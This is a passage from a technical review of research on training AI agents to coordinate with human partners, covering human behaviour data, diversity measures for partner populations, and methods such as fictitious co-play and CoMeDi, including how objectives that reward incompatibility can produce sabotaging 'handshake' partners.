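*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) shows why a lasting personal code is valuable. It uses 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from economic games, or about 1.5 decisions per person. Only 1,734 people (2.2%) had played at least five roles, so Jackson and colleagues could look for consistent individuals only in this small group. They gave a language model different personality profiles, identified the profile that best reproduced each person's choices, and found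 that the profiles fell into fewer than a dozen groups. These games mostly test attitudes such as trust and willingness to take risks, so the number of groups may be quite different for cooking or carrying furniture.

A short task that resembles the joint one seems to be a more useful measure of skill or attitude than a general test. Before their main experiment, Gill and colleagues had students play seven simple games in which they could take a safe payoff or risk trying to coordinate. They also tested the students' reasoning and their ability to recognise emotions from photographs of eyes. When the theory predicts investment, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the coordination games were about 4 percentage points more likely to invest. The difference was about 2 points for recognising emotions and smaller for reasoning. Students invested in 65% of cases overall, so even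 the best of these measures is a weak predictor of what a particular person will do. It can help a designer recruit a mixed group, but the designer still needs to watch people play together.

### How averaging loses the differences

Suppose a designer records the people in the meeting game, then pools all the rounds to build one average partner. In every round, this partner goes to A with probability 0.70, to B with probability 0.25 and to C with probability 0.05. These shares match the recordings exactly, but the partner has only about a one-in-a-million chance (0.25¹⁰) of going to B in all ten rounds, while a quarter of real people do so.

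The pooled partner's last choice also doesn't help predict its next one, so the best response is to go to A every time. An agent trained with this partner averages 7.0 points with real people, while one trained with separate A, B and C partners could average 9.7. The designer's original data contained the information needed to train the better agent, but averaging removed it.

Pooling does less damage if the model of people takes past behaviour into account. A model trained on the same recordings, but with earlier rounds as input, can learn that someone who has just gone to B will go there again. The clones of Carroll and colleagues respond only to the current state of the kitchen, so they cannot represent one person who keeps walking clockwise and another who keeps walking counterclockwise, only a mixture of the two.

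Skaggs and Crandall (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, found a similar problem in a game where players give tokens to others, keep them, or use them to attack. They fitted some models to average behaviour and others to the range of behaviour, using 100 settings of the same model to represent the range. One of the models fitted to the range was the best of the four they compared. This is supporting evidence rather than a test on a shared task, because players in this game compete for popularity and the recordings cover only a few hundred individual games.

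### Who is missing

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid online workers. All 606 participants in the team investment experiment came from one university's pool of volunteers. The people who tested Carroll and colleagues' agents were between 20 and 59 years old, although some agents of this kind are meant for the elderly. An older person may move more slowly, make different errors, or prefer to let the agent lead, and any of these can change the agent's best response.

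Rules for excluding data narrow the group further. Hawkins and colleagues left out pairs who reported a native language other than English and pairs who got too many figures wrong. This makes sense in a study of how English descriptions change, but an agent for the public will meet people in both groups. Online workers may hurry to get to the next paid task, and some of the low-accuracy pairs did appear to be rushing or guessing. If a designer keeps such games, it helps to ask the players what they were trying to do, since a hurried person and a confused person can produce similar recordings but need different help.

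Researchers can recruit outside the usual places. For *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), researchers took tablets to a festival in Barcelona to avoid relying on students, and recorded 8,366 decisions by 541 people over two days. When a player stopped responding, software played for them, and the researchers marked and discarded those 143 moves. Festival visitors are not a cross-section of the public either, and people who cannot easily use a tablet would still be missing. To collect data for a care robot, the designer would have to take the game to the homes where the robot will work.

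## Measuring how diverse a set of partners is

Fifty recorded people might play in fifty different ways or in only three. Researchers measure this variety with formulas, called diversity measures, that reduce a set of partners to a single number. Some use the paths partners walk or the actions they choose, while others use scores or written descriptions of strategies. Different measures often give conflicting results for the same set, so a designer has to know which differences each one captures.

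### Distance between paths

The most direct approach is to compare where two partners went. Because people walk at different speeds, researchers often use *dynamic time warping*, which matches every point on one path with at least one point on the other, never going backwards, and looks for the matching with the smallest total distance. For two paths x and y, the algorithm fills in a table:

$$D(i,j)=d(x_i,y_j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

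Here d is the distance between two positions, and D(i, j) is the smallest total distance for the first i points of x and the first j points of y. The last entry in the table is the distance between the paths. Averaging this distance over all pairs of partners gives a value for the whole set.

Suppose one cook walks down a corridor through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then stays at 3. Another waits for one step and passes through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Compared step by step, they are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 squares apart, a total of 3. Dynamic time warping gives a distance of 0, because it can match every position with the same position on the other path. It is therefore good for comparing routes, but it ignores timing differences such as a one-step pause, which can determine whether two cooks collide.

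Routes can also differ in ways that don't matter to the other player. Suppose the meeting game is played on a grid, with a block between the starting square and A. One partner walks around the top of the block to A and another walks around the bottom. Each route has seven squares. The first and last are shared, and each of the five in between is two squares from its counterpart on the other route, so the distance is 5 × 2 = 10. A third partner also takes the top route but turns up to B at the last step instead of down to A. If A and B are two squares apart, the distance between this path and the top route to A is 2. By path distance, the two partners who go to A therefore differ five times as much as the two who take the top route, although only the partner who goes to B needs the other player to go somewhere else.

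Small differences in movement matter more in some tasks than in others. Kang and colleagues point out that when two players carry an object together, a slightly different angle or force can change the outcome.

### Differences between actions

Other measures compare the probabilities with which partners choose their actions. Many of them use *entropy*, which shows how spread out a set of probabilities is:

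$$H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Entropy is 0 if the partner always chooses the same action, and ln k if it chooses equally among k actions. Zhao and colleagues average the policies of all n partners in a situation s and take the entropy of the result, which they call population entropy:

$$PE(s)=H(\bar\mu(\cdot\mid s)),\qquad \bar\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i(a\mid s)$$

If one partner always chooses A and another always chooses B, their average policy gives each place a probability of one half, and its entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. A single partner who picks A or B at random in every round has the same entropy, but the best response to that partner can't score more than 5 points on average, while the best response to either member of the pair can score 10.

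Zhao and colleagues started with a different measure, which adds the partners' average individual entropy to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. This divergence compares two sets of probabilities, and it becomes infinite if one partner sometimes does something that the other never does. The measure also requires comparing every pair of partners. Population entropy avoids both problems, and Zhao and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the original measure.

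Their measurements show why a high population entropy can be hard to interpret. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it rose from 0.988 without a diversity bonus to 1.791 with a strong one. Overcooked has six actions, so the maximum is ln 6, or 1.792, which a single cook acting completely at random would also reach. Five cooks who each always chose one action in a given situation could reach at most ln 5, or 1.609. Their video shows populations of five pairs of cooks, and if the measured population also had five members, some of its entropy must have come from cooks acting at random.

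*Jensen-Shannon divergence* removes this randomness by subtracting the partners' average individual entropy:

$$JSD(s)=H(\bar\mu(\cdot\mid s))-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\mu_i(\cdot\mid s))$$

The divergence is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 for the single random partner and 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 for the pair. It can also show how much diversity is lost by averaging people together. If the people in the meeting game are weighted by their shares of 70%, 25% and 5%, their population entropy and divergence are both 0.746. The pooled partner that imitates all of them has the same entropy but a divergence of 0.

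TrajeDi, a method for generating varied partners, calculates this divergence over complete games instead of single choices. The result can be misleading when partners differ in harmless ways. If one partner always takes a needless step at the start and the other never does, no game played by the first will match a game played by the second. The divergence is then at its maximum of 0.693, even if the two play identically after that step.

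*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier measure, expected action variation. It samples actions from each agent and averages the total variation distance between agents, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. The measure is 1 for the A and B partners, and 0.5 for an A partner and one who picks A or B at random.

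For continuous actions, such as pushing at a particular angle, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, use the Wasserstein distance W₂. It depends on how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and how far. Their measure, SND, averages this distance over all pairs of agents and over a set O of situations:

$$SND=\frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{o\in O}W_2\big(\mu_i(o),\mu_j(o)\big)$$

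Suppose two people push at average angles of 10° and 12°, and each person's angle varies with a standard deviation of 1°. The Wasserstein distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence are both 2. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1°, the divergence rises to 200, but the Wasserstein distance remains 2 because the average angles are still 2° apart.

Bettini and colleagues designed SND so that teams of different sizes are comparable and duplicate agents reduce the value. These properties are useful for describing a team but make the average a poor measure of coverage. Suppose each partner goes to place A, B or C, and two partners are 1 apart if they go to different places and 0 apart if they go to the same place. A set with one A partner and one B partner scores 1, and adding a C partner leaves the score at 1 even though the set now covers another place. Adding a second A partner then lowers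 the score to 5/6, even though the set still covers all three places. Any measure that averages distances over pairs has this problem, including average path distance.

The result also depends on which situations the designer includes. The top-route partners who go to A and B choose the same action in five situations and different actions in the sixth. Their divergence is 0.693 in the sixth, but 0.116 averaged over all six. Bettini and colleagues use situations that came up when the agents played, because a policy's actions in randomly chosen situations may mean little if it never trained in them.

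### Best-response diversity

Scores show which differences between partners matter to the other player. A *cross-play matrix* lists the score of every policy paired with every other policy, with self-play scores on the diagonal. But a self-play score can be a poor guide to what a partner can achieve. A cook who only fills pots delivers nothing when paired with a copy of itself, but may do very well with someone who serves the soup.

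Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, therefore pair each partner with the best responses to all the partners in the set. In their matrix, C_jk is the score of partner j with the best response to partner k:

$$C_{jk}=V(BR(\mu_k),\mu_j)$$

They call a difference between two partners superficial if the same best response works for both. Their measure, BRDiv, is high when each partner does well with its own best response and badly with those of the others:

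$$BRDiv=\sum_j C_{jj}+\sum_{j\ne k}(C_{jj}-C_{jk})+\sum_{j\ne k}(C_{jj}-C_{kj})$$

The two partners who take different routes to A score 10 with either best response, so BRDiv is 20 + 0 + 0 = 20. For an A partner and a B partner, the best responses here are always A and always B, respectively. The off-diagonal scores are then 0, so BRDiv is 20 + 20 + 20 = 60.

The table compares the measures, with entropy and divergence calculated at the point where the partners' choices differ.

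| Partners | Path distance | Entropy of the average policy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Best responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route to A and bottom route to A | 10 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Top route to A and top route to B | 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2 |
| One partner who picks A or B at random | No pair to compare | 0.693 | 0 | 1 |

BRDiv increases with the number of partners, so it is only useful for comparing sets of the same size. It also depends on which best responses are used, since a partner can have several. "Start at A, then follow the partner" scores 10 with an A partner, just like "always go to A", but it also scores 9 with a B partner. If the matrix uses this policy and its counterpart that starts at B, BRDiv for the A and B partners falls from 60 to 24, even though the partners haven't changed. A designer who reports BRDiv should therefore also describe the best responses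 used to calculate it.

Policies can also score low together for a less useful reason than having different conventions. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* that training for low cross-play scores can produce partners that test each other with a "handshake". In the meeting game, such a partner might open at C and then avoid the other player unless that player also opened at C. It scores 10 with a copy of itself and 0 with an agent that always goes to A, the same scores that a real difference in convention would produce.

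### The smallest set of best responses

If many partners need the same response, a designer may be able to represent them with far fewer training partners. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a *coverage set* as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. The designer needs at least one training partner for each policy in this minimum set, to give the cooperator a reason to learn it.

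For the A, B and C people in the meeting game, the three policies that each always go to one place form such a set. The policy that follows its partner cannot replace them, because it scores 9 with a B person and the definition requires the full 10. A designer who accepts a loss of 10% could cover all three groups with this one policy, so the number of responses needed depends on how much loss the designer accepts.

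A minimum coverage set can be larger than the smallest set that covers every partner. Suppose one partner picks A or B at random in every round, and another picks B or C. "Always B" is a best response to both, so that policy alone is enough. "Always A" and "always C" together also cover both partners, and neither policy can be removed, so this larger set meets the definition too.

The size of the set also depends on which partners the designer considers possible. If a partner could follow any fixed sequence of places over ten rounds, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, and the agent would need a different policy to score perfectly with each. Very few of those sequences resemble what a person would do. The definition is therefore most useful after the designer has decided which kinds of people the agent should be ready for.

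Rahman and colleagues also use a small walking game to show that BRDiv can favour the wrong set. Two players each walk to a corner of a grid, and their shared reward depends on where they end up:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to each partner is to go to that partner's corner, so full coverage requires a partner for each of the four corners. For a set with one partner per corner, BRDiv is 36 + 60 + 60 = 156. For a set with two A partners and two B partners, it is 40 + 80 + 80 = 200. BRDiv scores the two pairs of duplicates higher than full coverage because meeting at C or D earns less, and going to A or B works moderately well with partners who go to C or D.

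Rahman and colleagues address this by requiring each partner's own best response to beat the others by a minimum margin. Duplicates fail this requirement, while the four different partners meet it for any margin up to 2. In their experiments, only this method found all four corners. In a harder task, where players could collect three objects in six possible orders, it found four of the orders in one run and five in each of the other three.

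### Distance between descriptions

A designer can also describe each strategy in words and compare the descriptions. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scale it to length 1. For K descriptions with embeddings e₁ to e_K, the average distance is

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k^{\top}e_\ell)}$$

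The product of two embeddings is 1 if they are identical and smaller if they differ. A product of 0.87, for example, gives a distance of √(2 × 0.13), or about 0.51.

Under this measure, two cooks who are both "carrying onions to the pot" can count as similar even if they take different routes. The measure can also miss important differences. The descriptions "always goes to A" and "always goes to B" are nearly identical, so their embeddings may be close, even though the two partners need opposite responses.

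A partner may also not play as described, although any calculation based on the descriptions assumes that it does. Teiletche and colleagues had a language model write programs to play the described strategies, then showed the same model screenshots of the play and asked whether it matched the description. In Overcooked, the model classified the play as matching in 63% of the test games.

### Skill, mistakes and plausibility

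Two partners can have the same best response and still both belong in the training set. Someone who usually goes to A but sometimes goes to B by mistake has the same best response as someone who always goes to A, so a measure based on best responses counts them as duplicates. But a cooperator doesn't know which kind of person it has met, and only practice with partners who make mistakes gives it a reason to wait for a second one before moving to B.

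Diversity measures can also be biased by partners' skill. BRDiv is higher when partners score well with their best responses, so a set chosen for high BRDiv will tend to leave out beginners. Entropy has the opposite bias, because it is highest for a cook who presses keys at random. A simple remedy is to report each partner's score with its own best response alongside the diversity value.

None of the distances measures whether a person would play in a particular way. Teiletche and colleagues therefore have a language model rate each description from 0 to 5 for realism, relevance and specificity. When a model wrote 30 strategies independently, their total ratings averaged 14.45 out of 15, and their diversity was 0.446. The POPGEN method raised diversity to 0.728, but the average rating fell to 12.74. This suggests that increasing diversity can reduce quality, although the ratings come from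 a language model, and people may play in ways that it rates as unrealistic.

Researchers also disagree about which implausible partners to exclude. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue for keeping partners who sabotage the game because real teammates might do so, although in their own experiments they hid the information that such partners would need. Some evidence from Overcooked supports their argument, since several of Carroll and colleagues' participants deliberately got in the agent's way. Even so, a partner that relies on a secret handshake is an unrealistic model of a person who is trying to cook soup.

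### Does measured diversity predict performance?

A diversity measure is most useful if agents trained with higher-scoring sets of partners do better with new partners. In experiments on generalisation to new settings and co-players, McKee and colleagues showed that population size and varied training settings affect how differently agents behave. They also called for more sophisticated ways to measure diversity. Later experiments tested more directly whether measured diversity correlates with performance.

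Rahman and colleagues compared the BRDiv of different training sets with the scores that agents trained on them reached with handwritten partners. The correlation was 0.77 in a task where players had to meet at a corner and 0.80 in one where they collected objects together, so BRDiv accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in scores. The result did not hold in a cooking task where many test partners could do only part of the job. Agents trained with sets chosen for high BRDiv scored lower with the handwritten partners in that task than agents trained with other methods, as one might expect because BRDiv favours skilled partners.

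More diversity can make a team perform worse. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained simulated soccer teams while holding their System Neural Diversity (SND) at chosen values. In two-a-side games without kicking, teams did best at an SND of 0.2 and worse at 0.1 and 0.5. When players could kick, the best value was 0.75. In five-a-side games with kicking, teams without a limit on SND became extremely diverse and failed to learn the task. A designer therefore can't assume that the best value for one game will suit another.

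Another experiment suggests that a diversity measure can reveal abilities that do not show in the score. Two linked robots of different sizes had to pass through two gaps, one of which later narrowed. Teams whose members could behave differently learned to send the larger robot through the larger gap. When the narrow gap widened again, they scored no better than teams whose two robots shared a single policy, but their SND stayed high. When it narrowed a second time, the performance of the shared-policy teams dropped, while theirs did not. In both the soccer and the robot experiments, however, the teammates had trained together, so the results are little evidence of how well agents coordinate with partners they have not trained with.

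The most recent test does use new partners. Teiletche and colleagues trained each Overcooked agent with eight partners, which followed one, two, three, four, six or eight different strategies, with copies making up the rest. Average text distance rose from 0 with one strategy to 0.51 with four and then levelled off. With one or two strategies, every agent scored about 0 with at least one of the unfamiliar partners. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39. Adding the fourth strategy also raised the average score over all test partners by 34%.

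This supports training with several strategies, but not necessarily measuring their diversity by text distance. The number of strategies and the distance between them rose together, so either could explain the improvement. A clearer test would compare sets of the same size but with different distances between strategies. The test partners were also scripts, not people, and results varied widely between runs. In the main Overcooked comparison, the average score with the most difficult partner was 31.2, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs.

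### Choosing a measure

| Decision | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| Whether recordings contain different ways of moving | Path distance, followed by watching games that are far apart |
| Whether a model has averaged away differences between people | Jensen-Shannon divergence between people, compared with that between their models |
| Which of many proposed strategies to build first | Text distance, with a separate check for plausibility |
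| Whether two partners need different responses | Each partner's score with the other's best response |
| Whether a new partner adds something to the set | The current cooperator's score with that partner, compared with the best response's score |
| Whether the set includes people with little skill | Each partner's score with its own best response |

Best responses are the safest guide to which partners to leave out, provided that the designer keeps partners who differ in skill or in how often they make mistakes. This method takes a lot of computation, since 100 partners require training 100 best responses and playing 10,000 pairings to fill the matrix. The designer can first use text or path distance to reduce a large collection to a manageable size, as long as they also check some of the partners that seem to be duplicates.

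Recorded people are also harder to measure this way, because a best response needs a partner who can react to new moves and a recording can't. The designer first has to build a model of each person, and any habit missing from that model will also be missing from the cross-play matrix.

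## Simulated partners made different by the training objective

A designer can also produce varied partners without recording human play. The methods all start from self-play, which gives one convention per training run, and then try to make the runs turn out differently. Some rely on random variation between runs and also keep copies of partners saved partway through training. Others change the training objective by adding a bonus for unusual actions, subtracting the score a partner reaches with earlier partners, or penalising certain situations. None of these methods uses data from human games, so only a test with people can show whether the partners cover human habits.

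### Random starts and unfinished copies

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues published in 2021, trains the cooperator with 32 self-play agents from different random starts. Each agent appears as an untrained, a half-trained and a finished copy, which makes 96 frozen partners. The unfinished copies stand in for less skilled players, and including them more than doubled deliveries with a human proxy, from 4.7 soups per game to 10.6. With untrained partners, including them raised deliveries from 1.0 to 8.6. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped only when the unfinished copies were left out. Deliveries also rose from 8.4 with 4 self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but reached only 10.8 with 128.

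One likely reason is that people stood still for most of each game. Fully trained self-play agents seldom stand still, so a cooperator trained only with them has little practice with a motionless partner.

In the study with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games across the five original kitchens. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a behaviour-cloned partner (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). The fictitious co-play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured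 one.

Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and trained the clone in this comparison on half of that data. The study therefore shows that many simulated partners can be better than one clone built from very few games, but not that human data is unnecessary.

When fictitious co-play fails, it is usually because separate runs find the same convention. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports this in pairs of simulated robots that set a table or tidied a furnished apartment. When they set the table, most agents from different random starts reached for the bowl first. A cooperator trained with them could not adapt to a partner who reached for the fruit.

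A small game built by Sarkar and colleagues shows how separate training runs can arrive at the same solution. Two players each choose left or right three times, without seeing each other's choices. They score if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, whatever their other choices are. They can also score with one exact combination of all six choices. Players who choose at random find the easy solution in 1 game out of 4 and the hard one in 1 out of 64. Learning begins with nearly random play and strengthens whatever has worked, so run after run settles on the easy solution.

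In the meeting game, A, B and C are equally easy to find, so about a third of the runs should settle on each. In most kitchens, some solutions are easier to find than others, so extra runs mostly produce duplicates.

### A bonus for acting differently

A designer can instead train the partners together and make diversity part of the goal. If Div is some measure of diversity and α is its weight, training looks for the partners that maximise

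$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}V(\mu_i,\mu_i)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Div}(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n)$$

Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), from 2021, uses a diversity bonus based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the partners' complete games. It also trains one agent as a common best response to all the partners. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this works against the bonus, because partners that must all do well with the same agent also tend to be compatible with each other.

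Zhao and colleagues use the entropy of the average policy in their method, Maximum Entropy Population. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw one partner from the population and let it play with a copy of itself.
2. For each action it takes, calculate how probable that action is on average over the whole population.
3. Add a bonus to the reward, which is larger the less probable the action is.
4. Update the partner with the increased reward.

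With μ̄ for the average policy, the reward at step t becomes

$$r_t'=r_t-\alpha\ln\bar\mu(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose the partners in the meeting game go to A with an average probability of 0.90, to B with 0.09 and to C with 0.01, and α is 0.1. The bonus for going to C is 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.46, and the bonus for going to A is 0.01. A partner that meets its copy at C therefore earns 1.46 in that round, compared with 1.01 at A. As more partners move to C, the average probability of going there rises and the bonus for it shrinks, so the partners do not all end up at C.

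A cooperator then trains with the frozen population. In Zhao and colleagues' version, it practises more with difficult partners. They first tried the method in a one-move game where one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. Their method reached good self-play and cross-play scores sooner than TrajeDi.

The bonus depends only on how unusual an action is, so it also rewards harmless differences, such as taking another route to the same place. A cook could earn the bonus by stepping back and forth while the soup cooks. In a video of Zhao and colleagues' population, one cook leaves an onion in a random spot, and two plates in a row arrive where the routine calls for an onion. Partners like these may provide useful practice for working with clumsy people, but they add no new convention.

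The same weakness appears in the game with an easy and a hard solution. Sarkar and colleagues tested the ADAP method's bonus, which also compares action probabilities, in this game. At the bonus's usual weight, both partners almost always settled on the easy solution. Sixteen of the 64 combinations of choices count as the easy solution, so two partners can differ considerably while both using it. A larger weight sometimes produced the hard solution but made training less stable.

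Raising the weight also does not reliably increase diversity. In Coordination Ring, population entropy was 0.878 without a bonus, 0.840 with a weight of 0.01, 1.122 with 0.04 and 0.996 with 0.05. A designer would have to train several populations and compare them to choose a weight.

Szot and colleagues changed the bonus to depend on the sequence of situations in the game. Their partners share one network, which receives a label specifying which partner to play. A second network predicts the label from that sequence, and the partners earn a bonus when the prediction is correct. Two arm movements that leave the robot and the bowl in the same position no longer count as different. With new partners, the resulting cooperator succeeded 35% more often than one trained with a population that had learned together. However, a detour around the sofa still produces a different sequence of situations,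 so partners can also earn this bonus for harmless differences.

### Partners that score badly with each other

LIPO (learning incompatible policies, 2023) and CoMeDi (Sarkar and colleagues) measure how different two partners are by how well they score together. Both methods train each partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the other partners. Two cooks who differ only in their routes still score well together, so the training objective does not reward that difference.

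CoMeDi produces its partners one at a time.

1. Train the first partner by ordinary self-play and freeze it.
2. Let the next partner play with each of the earlier ones, and find the one with which it scores highest.
3. Update the new partner to raise its score with its own copy and lower its score with that earlier partner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new partner stops improving, then freeze it and start on the next.

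If μ* is the earlier partner that suits the new partner μₙ best, the new partner maximises

$$V(\mu_n,\mu_n)-\alpha\,V(\mu_n,\mu^*)$$

Sarkar and colleagues justify this with a simple measure of coverage. Match each person with the partner in the set that plays best with them, and average the scores. If a share p of people play exactly like the new partner, adding it to the set raises the average by at least

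$$p\,\big[V(\mu_n,\mu_n)-V(\mu_n,\mu^*)\big]$$

For example, if the set for the meeting game contains only an A partner, adding a B partner raises the average by 0.25 × (10 − 0) = 2.5 points. Adding a C partner raises it by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. A designer without human data doesn't know these shares, so the training objective leaves p out and treats B and C as equally good additions. Leaving p out helps training find rare conventions, but the objective rewards conventions that nobody uses just as much.

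This objective worked as intended in the game with an easy and a hard solution. The first partner settled on the easy solution. The objective then gave the second partner no credit for any version of that solution, because a partner using it would score as well with the first partner as with its own copy. The second partner consistently found the hard solution over ten separate starts.

### How partners learn to sabotage

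The weakness of this approach is that partners can use a handshake to score badly with others on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues describe a case of this in Overcooked.

1. A new partner cooks in much the same way as an earlier one, so the two score well together and the objective subtracts a large amount.
2. The new partner begins its games by putting a plate in an odd place. Its copy picks the plate up, but the earlier partner leaves it there and carries on with the onions.
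3. The plate now works as a recognition signal. If it is still there a few steps later, the other cook is not a copy.
4. In that situation, a lower score counts in the new partner's favour, so training reinforces whatever spoils the game, such as standing still until the end.
5. The signal costs a few steps in self-play, while the score with the earlier partner falls close to zero. The objective therefore rates the two as very different, even though they cook in the same way.

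Self-play does not correct this, because the copy always picks up the plate, so the spoiled games never occur. A cooperator that trains with this partner may learn to pick up the plate as a signal, which is useless with people. If it never discovers the signal, it scores almost nothing whatever it does, so those practice games are wasted.

Sarkar and colleagues measured sabotage in a game where two players stand on a line of five positions. In each of two turns, both must move one or two positions, and they score a point if they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so a player trying to score well would avoid it. When the second partner had trained only to score well with itself and badly with the first partner, a player stepped off the line in 16% of the games between the two.

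### Mixed-play, and why critics doubt it

CoMeDi's remedy is a third kind of training game called mixed-play. It begins with a phase of random length in which each player's action comes from either the new partner or the earlier one, chosen at random at every step. Then, without any announcement, the new partner takes over both roles for the rest of the game. Only this second phase counts, and here a high score is good. The full objective is

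$$V(\mu_n,\mu_n)-\alpha\,V(\mu_n,\mu^*)+\beta\,V_M(\mu_n,\mu^*)$$

where V_M is the score from the second phase and β is its weight. An untouched plate no longer proves that the other cook is a stranger. The game may be mixed-play, and then the new partner loses points by spoiling it.

Suppose the set for the meeting game already contains an A partner, and there are two candidates to add next. The honest candidate always goes to B. The saboteur opens at C as its handshake. If the other player doesn't also open at C, the saboteur chooses at random in every later round between the two places where the other player did not just go. Each candidate scores 10 with a copy of itself and 0 with the A partner, so the objective without mixed-play can't distinguish between them.

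In a mixed-play game, suppose one player went to C and the other to A in the first round, and the candidate then takes over both roles. Two honest copies meet at B in all nine remaining rounds, while two saboteurs keep avoiding each other and meet in only about three, so mixed-play favours the honest candidate.

The size of β matters, as the game on the line shows. The best possible score there is 2.

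| Weight of mixed-play (β) | Score with own copy | Score with the first partner | Games with a step off the line | Perfect games with the first partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

With a weight of 0.25, nobody stepped off the line, but the partner still made some poor moves to keep its score with the first partner low. With a weight of 1, it partly returned to the first partner's convention. A weight of 0.5 gave the best result. The first partner had scored 1.37 with a scripted player who leaned to the right but only 0.38 with one who leaned to the left, and the new partner scored 1.38 with the player who leaned to the left.

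In the human study, 25 participants played 40-second games. In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68 soups, and an agent trained by the same method without mixed-play averaged 2.48. In Cramped Room, the averages were 4.72 and 4.28. Only β differed between the populations used to train the two agents, so this is good evidence that mixed-play produces more useful partners. Sarkar and colleagues also describe the agent as better than human-level, but that claim is based on a single expert who played with eight other people and averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring (p = 0.045).

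The games also show which conventions people used. Sarkar and colleagues trained eight partners per kitchen and built a classifier to identify which partner best matched each situation from the human games. It found a match with a probability above 50% for fewer than half of the situations. Among those in Cramped Room, the first partner, which came from ordinary self-play, was the best match in only 5%, and the fifth partner in 45%. In Coordination Ring, the first partner was the best match in half the situations and three of the eight partners in none. The additional partners therefore covered behaviour that self-play had missed, but some of them matched nobody.

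Chaudhary and colleagues doubt that mixed-play solves the problem. They argue that an objective that rewards low scores with other partners always creates an incentive to be uncooperative, and that mixed-play counteracts this incentive without removing it. They also consider the resulting policies too rigid to cope with new partners.

Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge a loophole that supports this doubt. Mixed-play works only if repeating the signal lowers the score, but a cook waiting for a soup can turn to face a wall and back without losing any points. If two copies exchange such a signal throughout the game, they recognise each other as soon as the second phase of mixed-play begins and start to cooperate, so their score drops very little. An earlier partner never gives the signal, so the sabotage continues.

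It is unclear how often this happens in Overcooked, because Sarkar and colleagues report scores and players' comments for that game but don't count spoiled games. Their results suggest that mixed-play has some benefit, but a designer can't assume that it has removed all sabotage. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for difficult partners within a frozen model of cooperative play.

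### Blocking chosen situations

A newer method makes partners differ by penalising particular situations, and trains them alongside the cooperator (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*; a different group from the one behind *Moving Out*).

1. Choose one or more situations that have come up in training and treat them as blocked.
2. Let a partner policy that receives the blocked situations as input play with a copy of itself. It loses points whenever the game comes close to one of them.
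3. Let the cooperator play the normal game without telling it what is blocked. Half of its games are with copies of itself and half with the partner policy.
4. Update both policies and choose new situations to block.

The partner's reward in step 2 is

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where each s̃ is a blocked situation, the double bars give its distance from the new situation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In Overcooked, this is the distance between two lists of numbers in which a network summarises the kitchen, so it doesn't correspond exactly to squares on the floor.

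In the meeting game, a designer could block "both players at A" with a penalty of 2 points. The partner and its copy would then lose 1 point overall by meeting there, so they would settle on B or C. To make sure they choose C, the designer would have to block both A and B. In most kitchens, Kang and colleagues got the best results with one blocked situation, but in Coordination Ring they needed two.

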